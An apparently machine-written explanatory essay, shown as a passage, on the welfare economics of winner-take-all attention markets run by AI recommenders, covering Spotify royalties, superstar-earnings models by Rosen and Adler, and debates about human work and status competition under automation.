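# Welfare effects of winner-take-all attention markets run by AI recommenders

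## Attention, recommenders and the measure of welfare

In an attention market, sellers compete for people's limited time and attention, which they then turn into money or status. Examples include music streaming, online video and live game broadcasts. In each, a recommender steers much of the audience by predicting what each person will respond to and ranking what that person sees. A few performers can end up with most of the audience while many others compete for the rest. Economists have modeled how this happens, and researchers have measured performers' earnings on several current platforms. Nobody has yet observed an economy in which machines do most other work, so claims about attention markets in such an economy remain conjectures. The welfare question is how much value these markets create, how much they use up, and who ends up better or worse off.

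### One song, from upload to payment

A singer with 200 followers who releases a first song on the streaming service Spotify is a creator, meaning a person who publishes work or performances online in the hope of an audience. The song reaches Spotify through a distributor, a company that delivers recordings and passes on royalties. Spotify warns that most distributors charge a fee or commission. The singer can pitch the song to Spotify's playlist editors before release. Spotify does not guarantee a place on an editors' playlist, but a pitch made at least seven days ahead puts the song into the followers' Release Radar, a personal playlist of new music that changes every Friday.

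A new song is harder to get to listeners who don't already follow or play the artist. Spotify's *Getting music on Release Radar* explains that these listeners get the song only if the system predicts they will like it. The playlist includes one song per artist per week and keeps an unheard song for up to four weeks. Its order depends on release date and on how much the listener is predicted to like each song, based on past listening. Spotify uses searches, plays, skips and saves to build a "taste profile" for each listener. It also uses other users' behaviour, so the first listeners' reactions can affect who hears the song next.

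Listeners pay a subscription or hear advertisements instead of paying for each song. Spotify allocates roughly two-thirds of its music revenue to rightsholders, who pay artists under their own contracts. It divides the recording royalties each month by share of streams, so an artist with 1% of the streams in a country brings in 1% of the recording royalties there. To earn royalties, a track must first reach 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months, from an undisclosed minimum number of different listeners. Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility* gives the example of a song with 750 streams in its first month and 500 in its second, which earns royalties only on the 500.

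### Why ranking does the work of price

The economist Herbert Simon described the scarcity of attention in a 1971 essay on organisations in an information-rich world. He used the example of his neighbours' rabbits, which had multiplied, to observe that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient, and Simon urged friends to include their reading time when working out what the *New York Times* cost them.

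*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) retells another of Simon's examples. A foreign ministry's teletypes kept falling behind whenever a lot was happening in the world, so the ministry replaced them with much faster printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the minister and the staff could read any faster.

Spotify carries well over 100 million tracks. At three minutes each, hearing every track once would take more than 570 years, so there has to be some way of selecting the few a person hears. In most markets, buyers narrow their choices largely by price. A streaming subscriber pays nothing extra for another song, which makes sense because one person's listening doesn't use up the recording for anyone else. But each minute of a listener's time can go to only one song. Pricing songs individually wouldn't help much with unfamiliar ones, because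 a listener has to hear a song to know what it is worth.

A platform could sell the places in its lists to the highest bidder, as it does with advertising slots, but a bid reflects what exposure is worth to the bidder, and the listener may want something else. *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) formalizes this conflict. "Pull" measures how much of the value a platform could deliver reaches the person paying attention, and "push" is the equivalent for people who want to be noticed. More push can sometimes help both sides, as when an unexpected message is welcome. On digital platforms it often lowers pull, because an item that takes a place in the list displaces something the person would have preferred.

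Spotify sells a limited form of promotion called Discovery Mode. An artist or label chooses priority songs, and the system becomes more likely to recommend them, though Spotify does not guarantee this. In exchange, Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from streams of those songs in the parts of the service where the feature operates. Artists need at least 25,000 monthly listeners to qualify, which excludes those with small audiences.

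Wojtowicz and colleagues find that recommenders on search engines, video sites and shops all work in three steps. They score each item for its likely relevance to a particular person, sort the items by score, and lay them out so that people notice the highest-ranked first. Attention declines further down the list, so one common formula for judging ranked lists gives the first place a weight of 1, the second about 0.63 and the tenth about 0.29.

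### Winner-take-all markets

A market is winner-take-all when rewards depend on how performers compare with their rivals and a few at the top collect most of the rewards. The name exaggerates slightly, since runners-up usually get something, and it covers two different ways of paying people.

A tournament organiser can fix the prize for each rank before play begins. A first prize of $100,000 then stays the same whatever the winning margin or the size of the audience. A singer's streaming income, by contrast, grows with the audience. Spotify (2026) reports that the top 80 artists each generated more than $10 million in royalties on the service in 2025, while the artist ranked 100,000th generated about $7,300. Each of the 80 therefore generated at least 1,300 times as much. These figures are royalties before labels and others take their share, so they overstate what many of the artists took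 home.

In a contest for a fixed prize, extra effort can only change who wins, although spectators may enjoy the better play. A creator whose income depends on audience size may earn more by reaching people who previously had nothing they liked. Streaming royalties fall between the two cases. Within a month the pool is fixed, so a larger share for one track means smaller shares for others, but over several years good music may attract subscribers and enlarge the pool.

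### The welfare account

Economists define welfare as the sum of gains and losses to everyone a market affects. For an attention market, this means adding the value to viewers or listeners beyond what they would have got from spending the time another way, the value to advertisers, and the earnings and enjoyment of contestants, then subtracting production costs, the value of the alternatives that contestants gave up, and harm to other people. A contestant is anyone who spends time, money or effort competing for a limited set of prizes, whether or not they win.

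Counting payments takes some care because one party's income is another's expense. The figures in the table are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. The table includes the platform because most of the money passes through it.

| Party | Receives | Gives up | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | Enjoyment 100 | Subscriptions 40 | +60 |
| Advertisers | Value of extra sales 30 | Advertising fees 20 | +10 |
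| Platform | Subscriptions and fees 60 | Royalties 40, running costs 10 | +10 |
| Contestants | Royalties 40, enjoyment of the work 15 | Production costs 20, lost alternatives 45 | −10 |
| Everyone else | Nothing | Harm 5 | −5 |
| Total | | | +65 |

Subscriptions, fees and royalties each appear once as a gain and once as a loss, so removing them leaves the total at 65, which is 145 of enjoyment and extra sales minus 80 of costs and harm. If the platform raised royalties from 40 to 50, the contestants would break even, the platform's profit would disappear, and the total would stay the same. The example also shows that a market can be worth a good deal overall even if the contestants as a group lose money and time.

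*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, applies the same logic to taxes, grants and fines, which cost the payer exactly what the recipient gains. It excludes payments for a good or service from its definition of a transfer. A subscription is such a payment, so the money cancels out, but the music and the work that went into making it still count. The manual adds that transfers usually have effects of their own. Higher royalties might persuade more people to take up music, which would change production costs, the alternatives given up and the supply of songs.

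Economists call lost alternatives opportunity cost, the value of the next best use of something. If a nurse spends a year trying to become a full-time streamer, the loss includes a year of nursing. Automation could change this loss more than the other losses. If no employer would hire someone, less is lost when that person spends a year trying to become a streamer. How much less depends on how many other careers close, which is conjecture.

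### What unequal earnings do and do not imply

Suppose a thousand listeners all prefer the same singer. If they hear only that singer, the singer earns everything and the listeners could not be better served. Spreading the plays evenly over ten singers would equalise the singers' incomes, but every listener would mostly hear singers they like less. Total welfare can therefore be higher when earnings are very unequal than when they are equal.

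Concentration can still accompany a real loss when a creator whom some users prefer disappears. *Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz) describes a model with two creators and eight users. The recommender sends each user to the creator who suits that user best, which gives one creator five users and the other three. Any creator with fewer than four users leaves the platform, so the second creator leaves and the three users who preferred that creator must make do with the first. If the recommender had instead sent the second creator one of the first creator's users who had little preference between the two, both creators would have stayed and total user welfare would have been higher. This result comes from a very simple model in which the recommender knows everyone's tastes, the tastes never change, and users have no other platform to go to.

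Distribution also matters in its own right, because an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. *The Green Book 2026* lets analysts account for this by weighting each pound a group receives. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. A pound counts as about 2.5 pounds for a group on half the national median income, and about 0.4 for a group on twice the median. Analysts who use the weights must also show the unweighted figures, so that readers can tell a change in the total from a change in who receives it.

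### Rank, rivalry and harm to outsiders

A seller's private gain can differ from what the sale adds to the total, and three concepts help to explain why.

A positional good is a good whose value to its holder depends on rank, so one person can rise only if another falls. The top place on a music chart is one. Suppose the singer in second place buys $5,000 of promotion and moves up, and the displaced singer then buys $5,000 of promotion and moves back. The chart is unchanged, but $10,000 worth of promoters' work has been used up. The House Judiciary Committee (2021) in the United States raised a related concern in a letter to Spotify about Discovery Mode, then in a pilot phase. The committee warned of a "race to the bottom" in which artists feel they must accept lower royalties to be heard. If every eligible artist joined, none would gain much on the others. In the welfare account, however,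 the forgone royalties would cancel out because they would be a payment to Spotify, whereas the promoters' hours cannot be recovered.

Business stealing is the part of a seller's gain that comes from rivals and adds nothing to total value. Suppose a new song gets 1,000 plays, 900 of them from listeners who would otherwise have played something they liked just as much. Those 900 plays shift royalties from others to the new singer and leave the listeners no better off. The song's contribution is the other 100 plays, by people who had found nothing else they wanted to hear. The rivals' lost royalties should not be counted as harm to others, because the new singer's royalties already offset them.

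An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction that the price does not reflect. For example, a video that makes a false claim about vaccines may amuse its viewers and earn its creator money, but also cause a child who never saw it to catch measles. Outsiders can also benefit. A survey of research from CEPR, a network of economists, reports that social media increases people's knowledge of the news and is also linked to misinformed beliefs and offline hate crimes.

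### Clicks and watch time as measures of value

Value to viewers is the hardest part of welfare to observe. Platforms infer preferences from recorded behaviour, such as clicks, skips and minutes watched, but a song that plays to an empty room still counts as a stream. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, the system generally cannot observe a listener's true satisfaction with a playlist.

*News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reviews what economists know about the gap between what people click on and what they really want. When clicks reflect what people want, a recommender that increases engagement also saves them searching and finds them better matches. Clicks are misleading when people choose something tempting that leaves them worse off later. In one of the reviewed studies, Epstein and colleagues examined the feeds of 715 American users of X.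 Posts from the accounts that users had chosen to follow reflected the values they said they held, but the values amplified by the engagement-based ranking correlated negatively with those stated values. Because stated values are only survey answers, the comparison does not directly test wellbeing, but it suggests that ranking can distort a selection of sources that people made well.

Measuring welfare by what people will pay gives a different result again. Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer, whose work Capozza and colleagues also cover, used quasi-random variation in when readers of a news site were asked to subscribe. They found that engagement data severely underestimated demand for investigative journalism, and that what readers would pay for differed systematically from what they would give their attention to. This evidence is about news, and the gap may be smaller for songs or games, where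 people mostly want to be entertained.

Watch time has another defect, which follows from Simon's point about the time it takes to read a newspaper. An hour of viewing is an hour the viewer cannot spend on anything else. If one service gives a person as much enjoyment in twenty minutes as another gives in an hour, the second has three times the watch time but is worse for the viewer.

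## Would status competition become the main way to rise?

This section examines the premise that automation will leave status ladders as the main way to rise for people who own little capital. A status ladder is a ranking, such as a music chart or an esports league, through which a person without wealth can gain income or standing. Capital means the machines, buildings and shares that bring in income without their owner's labour. A nurse who spends a year trying to become a streamer can usually go back to nursing, but someone whose occupation has been automated cannot go back to it and may come to see an audience as the only remaining way to rise.

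Status competition would become the main way to rise only if wages from ordinary work fell so far that a job no longer improved a person's position much. People must still be able to meet their basic needs, through public payments or very cheap goods, because someone short of food can't spend years building an audience. They must also keep wanting rank once they are comfortable, and audiences must still prefer human performers when machines can sing and play as well as people can. This is conjecture, though there is some evidence on each point.

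### Relative needs

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that people might then work fifteen hours a week. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only because meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. He thought growth could satisfy absolute needs fairly soon, but conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, because standing out takes more as general living standards rise.

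Fred Hirsch developed the point in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Economic growth can supply more radios, but not more top jobs or secluded houses on the same lake. When everyone gets richer, people bid more for these positional goods. Hirsch compared the result to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. As ordinary goods become cheap, competition for rank should take up more of people's money and effort.

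Keynes and Hirsch give good reasons to expect that comfortable people will still want rank. They give much less reason to expect people to seek it by performing, since people can also pursue it through property, public office or a better school for their children.

### When goods cost nothing

In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) take the idea to its limit by imagining a machine that makes any good or service at no cost. At first only some consumers have one. Productivity rises in the industries whose products the machine can make, while other work takes as many hours as before. Where hours don't fall, employers must still match pay elsewhere, so their services become relatively expensive, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. Alfano and Maffettone accept that demand for labour might fall during this phase.

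Eventually everyone has the machine and prices drop to zero. A pair of Prada sneakers that now costs €870 no longer sets its wearer apart, because anyone can have the same pair. But each person still has only 24 hours in a day, so people who want to show their rank turn to things that took someone else's time. Alfano and Maffettone conclude that work, money and labour markets would survive. Free goods would be useless as pay, so people would in effect trade their own time for other people's.

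They admit that the argument fails if the machine can also copy human beings. The argument also depends on buyers being able to recognise human time. The shirtmaker Charles Tyrwhitt offers to embroider initials on factory-made shirts so that they look handmade. Alfano and Maffettone cite this as a sign that people value handwork, but it also shows how easily a seller can fake handwork.

The thought experiment also supports the premise less than it first appears to, because the people competing for rank in it are the buyers. The embroiderer they hire can earn a living from the work without an audience.

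### Imas's case for human work

The economist Alex Imas reaches a similar conclusion from spending data and experiments. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are worth more because a human helps provide them. Imas's *What will be scarce?* begins with Starbucks, which spent years automating its coffee-making, then reversed course after deciding that hospitality kept customers in its cafes. The company is now hiring more baristas per store.

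About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines made food cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas cites estimates by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for the rest. If AI makes most goods cheap, people will again have money left over, and they will spend it on whatever they want more of as they get richer. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth. The gap was much wider for dining out, entertainment and education, where human contact is often part of what people are buying.

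Imas also argues that people want some things more when other people can't have them. In experiments with Kristof Madarasz, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random subset of people would be excluded from getting it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and because the exclusion was random, they couldn't infer anything from it about the product's quality. In an experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints made with different amounts of AI involvement. Offering one copy instead of many raised the value of human-made art by 44%, but that of AI-made art by only 21%. Imas infers that people regard anything made with AI as reproducible, however few copies the seller promises.

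In a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described the art result more starkly, saying that the number of copies made no difference to the price of the AI print. In both accounts, exclusivity matters more for human work, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The experiments concern objects that one person can own and another can't. Imas extends the conclusion to nurses, teachers and baristas, whom the experiments did not test. Extending it to attention markets is harder still, because a video that anyone can watch is not exclusive. A private lesson or a small concert can be, so these results favour small-scale human work over performance for millions.

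Imas claims only that labour's share of national income will remain substantial, not that it will hold steady. Imas limits the argument mainly to rich countries and worries about poorer ones that depend on making commodities for export.

### Trammell's reply

The economist Philip Trammell doubts that even this much will hold in the long run. Trammell's essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), starts with a model that favours human work. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. A person's satisfaction is

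u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can give this person up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so the person has no strong preference for human services. But the supply of machines (K) grows while the supply of human labor (L) stays fixed at 1. Each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last, so its price falls. The share of spending that goes to human services therefore rises from 12% when K is 2 to 33% when K is 4 and 93% when K is 8.

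This result depends on the ceiling of 10, the most satisfaction that any quantity of machine-made goods can provide. Trammell thinks that inventors will keep raising the ceiling by finding new kinds of goods. We can represent this by replacing the first term with N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N is the ceiling. If N grows in step with K, an extra machine-made good always adds the same satisfaction. If N equals K, the human share of spending falls from 33% when K is 2 to 11% when K is 8, and to about 1% when K is 100.

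Trammell gives the example of an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share of spending on singers stayed negligible. In the United States today, the entire arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of GDP, and its wages make up less than 0.6%.

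Viewers' limited time is a further obstacle. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might turn down even free human performances. Trammell grants that some human performances may keep their audiences. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch bots, and it is hard to imagine them ever preferring robot football.

Both economists cite work by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Hubmer also found that labour's share of income fell as the country grew richer, because new technology kept creating uses for capital. Imas takes this as evidence of two opposing forces, and Trammell notes that the one lowering labour's share has been stronger. They disagree partly about which kinds of work to consider. Imas told Patel that performers are the wrong comparison and gave the example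 of a doctor. Software could take over the doctor's paperwork and phone calls, and patients might still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person.

### Care and performance

The kind of human work people pay for matters a great deal in attention markets, because spending on care creates jobs for many people, while spending on recorded performance can go to very few. Ten times as many patients need roughly ten times as many nurses, and the same is broadly true of pupils and teachers, or hotel guests and staff. But a singer can record a song once for ten listeners or ten million. This difference is central to Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstar earnings.

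The premise fails if care, teaching and hospitality absorb most of the workers whom automation displaces, because most people would then have ordinary jobs and would compete for an audience only if they wanted to. Imas puts employment in these and similar services at nearly 50 million people in the United States, so they already employ many more people than performance does.

Their present size doesn't settle the question, though, because machines can't yet do most of this work. Trammell notes in a Forethought essay that many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, which suggests that a human presence doesn't add value to every service. Imas acknowledged to Patel that nobody has the data to say which jobs are relational. Imas proposes asking customers how much they would pay for a service if a human did a particular task, and how much if a machine did it.

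Besides relational work, verifying AI output could offer careers to people who have no audience. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI agents do most tasks cheaply but people have trouble checking the results. They expect human work to move partly towards status and human connection, and partly towards directing AI, verifying its output and taking responsibility for it. But they also predict that firms will automate the junior tasks through which people now learn to verify.

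Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, asks how people would get relational jobs. Credentials are one obstacle. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey forecast, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that roughly 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. They expect much of the growth in better-paid work to come in healthcare, construction and management. About 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification, and only about one in seven of the workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining. Streaming requires no licence, so some people may try to build an audience even while hospitals are short of staff.

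### Who would pay?

A reader commenting on Imas's essay objected that it assumes the gains from automation will reach the general population. If they don't, far more people could be offering relational work than customers can pay for. In an imaginary town of 1,000 adults, ten people own all the machines and each wants 20 human helpers, which makes 200 jobs for the other 990 people. The remaining 790 could teach, cook and care for one another, but they would need money to pay each other. A public payment to everyone would let them buy these services, so the size of the relational sector depends heavily on taxes and ownership.

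Imas argues that the desire for exclusivity is comparative, so the rich will keep finding human services to buy long after they have enough of everything else. Imas accepts that time sets some limit on this. An owner can get around that limit by hiring an entourage for show, without spending time with each member. But owners may prefer to compete in other ways. Trammell points out in a Forethought essay that rich people also gain status by owning sports teams and rocket companies, or just by having more money than their rivals. None of these requires much hired labour once machines can do the work.

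Governments could pay for relational work directly. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

Even with enough jobs for everyone, a surplus of applicants would hold pay down. Imas told Patel about American telephone operators. Companies automated their work over about twenty years from 1920, and most operators found other jobs, but at lower pay. If that happened widely, unemployment could stay low while ordinary work stopped being a way to rise.

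### Inherited capital

Today, a rich person who wants to make a great film or start a successful company has to find talented people and persuade them to help. Talent is hard to recognise in advance, and many gifted people would rather work on their own projects. Talented people without money therefore have something valuable to sell. If the rich could instead run thousands of copies of a highly capable AI, they could buy results directly, and talented people would lose much of their bargaining power. People who were rich when this happened could stay rich and leave their fortunes to their children, while people without capital would have no comparable way to catch up.

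Forecasts differ on how badly off this would leave workers. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, while most people live better than before on income from investments and other sources. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating labour, so it has an interest in the answer. In the Forethought essay, Trammell considers higher wages the more straightforward prediction. People and machines can gain by trading unless machines are better at everything by the same margin. Wages could then rise in absolute terms even as they shrank to almost nothing as a share of total income. A worker might live very comfortably but have no realistic chance of catching up with someone who inherited a fortune.

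The argument assumes that property rights last and that governments don't spread ownership more widely. If it is right, it strengthens the case that people without capital would try to rise through sport, entertainment and perhaps politics, where the public may insist on humans. But money helps in those fields too, because it pays for coaching, promotion and years of practice without a wage.

Status competition is most plausible as the main way to rise in an economy where public payments or cheap goods cover basic needs, care and teaching pay poorly or are hard to enter, and people still want to watch other people perform. Even then, very few people might rise by performing. Trammell's Forethought essay considers a future in which wages remain a noticeable share of income only because a few top entertainers earn so much. Others might gain status in the many smaller rankings within local communities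 and hobbies, though most of these bring little income.

### Employment so far

Some recent American evidence fits the first step of the premise, the loss of ordinary careers. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on office careers. Its main finding, as Irwin and Brown summarise it, is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. The researchers attribute this gap to weaker hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed across the economy as a whole.

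The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so the loss of office work has not meant a general loss of work.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the occupations that used AI most fell by 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was largest among service workers and the lowest paid, and there was no significant effect on top earners.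 If that pattern lasts, automation could make it harder to rise through ordinary work, even without mass unemployment.

As a warning about forecasting, Imas told Patel that the share of prime-age Americans in work was the highest on record apart from 2000. In the early nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo correctly predicted that machines would take over many existing jobs, but he did not foresee the new jobs that replaced them. High employment today is evidence against the idea that careers in general have already closed. But the measure counts a badly paid job the same as a good one, and it comes from an economy where much of the work still needs people.

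None of these studies tracked whether people who missed out on office jobs tried to build an audience. Employment figures can count both a graduate who becomes a care assistant and one who lives off a gaming channel as employed, though the first is evidence against the premise and the second is evidence for it.

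## How large audiences turn small differences into superstar earnings

Economists speak of a superstar effect when small differences in talent or popularity produce very large differences in earnings. Sherwin Rosen gave the standard explanation of very high performer incomes in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), using a model that combines two ideas. Imperfect substitution means that several mediocre performances don't make up for missing one excellent performance. Joint consumption means that many people can enjoy the same performance, so a bigger audience costs the performer little extra.

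Schulze's handbook entry *Superstars* quotes Rosen's example of a surgeon who saves 10% more lives than other surgeons. Most people would pay more than 10% extra for that surgeon. But surgeons can't serve millions at once as recorded singers can, which limits the income gap between surgeons.

### From talent to income

Each performance costs a listener the ticket price, p, plus a cost of consuming it, s, such as travel and an evening's time. The evening takes just as long if the singer is bad. If z is the quality of the performance, the full price of each unit of quality is

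v = (p + s)/z.

Listeners look for the lowest full price, so competition pushes every singer who sells tickets to the same full price, v. Rearranging gives the ticket price each singer can charge, p = vz − s.

Suppose a listener's evening is worth $20 (s) and each unit of quality is worth $1 to the listener (v). A singer of quality 30 can charge $10, and a singer of quality 33 can charge $13. The second singer is 10% better but can charge 30% more, because the listener gives up an evening worth $20 either way.

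The better singer also attracts a bigger audience. Serving more people costs more, and in Rosen's full model quality can also fall as the crowd grows. A simpler version leaves quality equal to talent, q, and lets C(m) stand for the cost of serving m people. Each singer then chooses the audience size that gives the highest net revenue:

R(q) = the maximum over m of (vq − s)m − C(m).

If the cost of adding one more listener rises by $1 for every 100 people, the weaker singer sells 1,000 tickets at $10 and earns $5,000 after costs. The stronger singer, who is 10% more talented, sells 1,300 tickets at $13 and earns $8,450, or 69% more.

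R(q) is convex, meaning each extra step of talent adds more income than the one before. This is because an improvement worth v to every listener raises the singer's income by v times the size of the audience, and better singers have bigger audiences. For example, a third singer of quality 27 would clear only $2,450. The three singers' talents are evenly spaced at 27, 30 and 33, but the step from 27 to 30 adds $2,550 and the step from 30 to 33 adds $3,450. A few people can therefore earn very high incomes without having extraordinary gifts.

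Recording makes the gaps in earnings much larger. Suppose it makes the cost of adding a listener rise by $1 for every 10,000 people instead of every 100. Singers supply far more music, which pushes v down. If v falls to $0.70 and s stays the same, the weaker singer charges $1 and still makes a $5,000 profit, while the stronger singer charges $3.10 and makes $48,050. If v falls to $0.65, the weaker singer can't attract listeners even for free and has to leave the market, but the stronger one still makes about $10,500. Listeners gain in both cases because they pay less for each unit of quality.

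With free copying and no crowding, the best performer in this model would serve everyone. Schulze points out that there are many more film and rock stars than the model predicts, because tastes differ and people like variety.

### When a star's pay equals the value added

Very unequal incomes can be efficient in Rosen's competitive setting because anyone equally good can undercut the star. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, a handbook chapter with the same title as Adler's 1985 article, argues that a star can be both hugely popular and hugely rich only if the star's advantage in talent is neither too small nor too large. If several artists have the same top talent, one of them may still serve the whole market, but that star will earn no more than the worst-paid rival could earn in another job. A star far better than everyone else might do best by charging a high price and selling to only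 some of the audience.

The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* describes an argument by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine that cheap reproduction can create superstars even under perfect competition.

A matching model by Marko Terviö makes the link between pay and contribution more exact. *Superstars and Mediocrities*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), explains that the best workers in this model go to the largest firms. If the top worker's talent fell to the lowest level, everyone else would move up one place, and total output would fall by exactly that worker's pay.

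An invented example shows the same result in an attention market. A million viewers each watch one performance, and they value the best performer at $10 and the runner-up at $9.90. Copying is free, both performers would rather work for very little than not work, and nobody cares how many other people are watching. The runner-up can cut the price almost to zero, so the star can charge only about $0.10 without losing viewers. The star earns about $100,000, which equals the value the star adds, because without the star each viewer would watch a performance worth $0.10 less.

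### When advertisers pay

Now suppose viewers watch for free and advertisers pay $1 per viewer, no matter who performs. Nobody charges the performers for access to the audience, and the advertisements don't bother anyone. Every viewer chooses the star because the star is slightly better and costs nothing extra. The star earns $1 million for the same $100,000 of added value.

The added value goes to the viewers, who each get a performance worth $0.10 more without paying for it. The runner-up would otherwise have received the star's $1 million, so all of the star's income in this example is business stealing.

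The difference arises because performers can't compete by paying people to watch. If they could, the runner-up would offer each viewer up to $1 of the advertising money. The star would have to pay about $0.90 per viewer to keep the audience, and would again be left with $100,000. The star would also earn less if a platform kept most of the advertising money, though the value added would not change.

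Subscription streaming is partly similar, because a song that is barely better than its rival earns the full royalty share for each stream it gains. The pay a star receives beyond the value they add is only a transfer, but it makes high earnings a poor guide to how much the audience gained and gives performers a strong reason to compete over small advantages.

### Popularity as an advantage

Adler's 1985 theory assumes instead that many artists are talented enough to be stars. The more people know about an artist, the more they enjoy the work. They learn by listening, talking to friends and reading, and it is easier to find friends and articles that discuss a popular artist. People therefore benefit from following the artists that others follow.

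This means someone can become a star without being more talented than their rivals. If listeners choose at random among equally good singers, one singer will attract slightly more of them by luck. Other listeners then switch to that singer, and feedback from popularity rankings can widen the lead. Talent is then difficult to compare, because a fair test would need listeners who know the star and a rival equally well, and most know only the star.

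Suppose two singers are equally good, and a song by either is worth $9 to a listener, plus $1 if everyone else is listening to the same singer. The established star can charge up to $1 even when the newcomer charges nothing, because the star's existing audience adds that extra $1 of value. With a million listeners, the star earns up to $1 million, although the newcomer would have been just as good in the star's place.

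Concentration still has value here, because if every listener followed a different singer, nobody would get the extra $1 of enjoyment. Adler accepts that this makes some concentration efficient, but argues that prices may be too high because equally talented artists can't enter on equal terms.

Artists who give up also lose something. Other artists pick up their sales, but nobody gains the enjoyment they got from the work, which Adler calls psychic income. Adler contrasts them with plumbers, whose customers don't care about fame, so a good plumber can usually find work when there is full employment. Adler considers it efficient for artists to leave if they lose their audiences because they are less talented. But if they are just as good as the star, their lost enjoyment has to be weighed against what the audience gains from following the same person.

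The audience's gain is hard to measure. Adler proposes using laws that require radio stations to play local music, such as France's requirement that 40% of songs be in French. If such a law spreads listening more widely and record sales fall, the size of the fall gives some idea of how much buyers valued the earlier concentration. Adler suggests this method for future research and doesn't report an estimate.

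### Stars who earn more than they add

In *Superstardom and Monopolistic Power*, Borghans and Groot (1998) argue that media stars earn more than their marginal contribution to welfare, the value that would disappear if they left the market. Adler explains their reasoning with two artists and two consumers. Both consumers value artist A at $1 and artist B at $2. If their work can't be copied, each artist can serve only one consumer, so A earns $1 and B earns $2.

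When copying becomes free, B can sell to both consumers but has to charge about $1 to keep them, and so still earns only $2. If B charged $1.50, each consumer would gain $0.50 from buying B's work, but A could attract both by charging $0.25, which would leave each of them $0.75 better off. Borghans and Groot conclude that talent differences and copying aren't enough to explain superstar incomes. They think consumers must also have a special attachment to watching the person known to be the best.

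Adler replies that this argument contradicts itself. If a low price fully compensates people for A's lesser talent, B's greater talent is no longer a reason to prefer B. People could still prefer B for being more popular, but that is Adler's own argument.

Rosen's explanation could still hold in larger markets. In the two-person example, doubling the audience exactly offsets halving the price. With ten consumers and the same two artists, B would earn $2 before copying and could earn about $10 afterwards by charging each consumer $1. When copying reaches people who previously had no performer, the larger audience can easily outweigh the lower price.

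Borghans and Groot also object to Adler's theory. They argue that if many artists could become the star, each would spend money on promotion to improve their odds, which would reduce the star's income. Adler answers that when there are many contenders, each has only a small chance and so will spend little, leaving the winner able to become rich. But this addresses only the winner's income, and a full account of welfare must also include what all the losers spent.

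### Talent or luck?

Early attempts to separate talent from popularity were inconclusive. William Hamlen studied 115 singers active between 1955 and 1987 and measured their talent by the harmonic content of their voices. Singers with better voices sold more records, but sales rose much less than in proportion to voice quality, while Rosen's theory predicts that they rise more than in proportion. Schulze objects that voice quality leaves out charm, lyrics and stage presence, and mentions Bob Dylan as a star without a harmonic voice.

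Kee Chung and Raymond Cox found that the number of gold records per artist followed a pattern that a snowball process can produce without any differences in talent. Schulze replies that the same pattern could arise if people choose what they think is best, have somewhat different tastes, and like some variety.

The Queen Elisabeth piano competition gives cleaner evidence that success depends on more than talent. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that the randomly assigned order of performance affected the results, and that pianists who did well went on to have more successful careers. Adler suggests that winning gives audiences someone to agree on. But a prize could also persuade people that the winner is better, and the finding doesn't show which explanation is right.

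### How markets miss new talent

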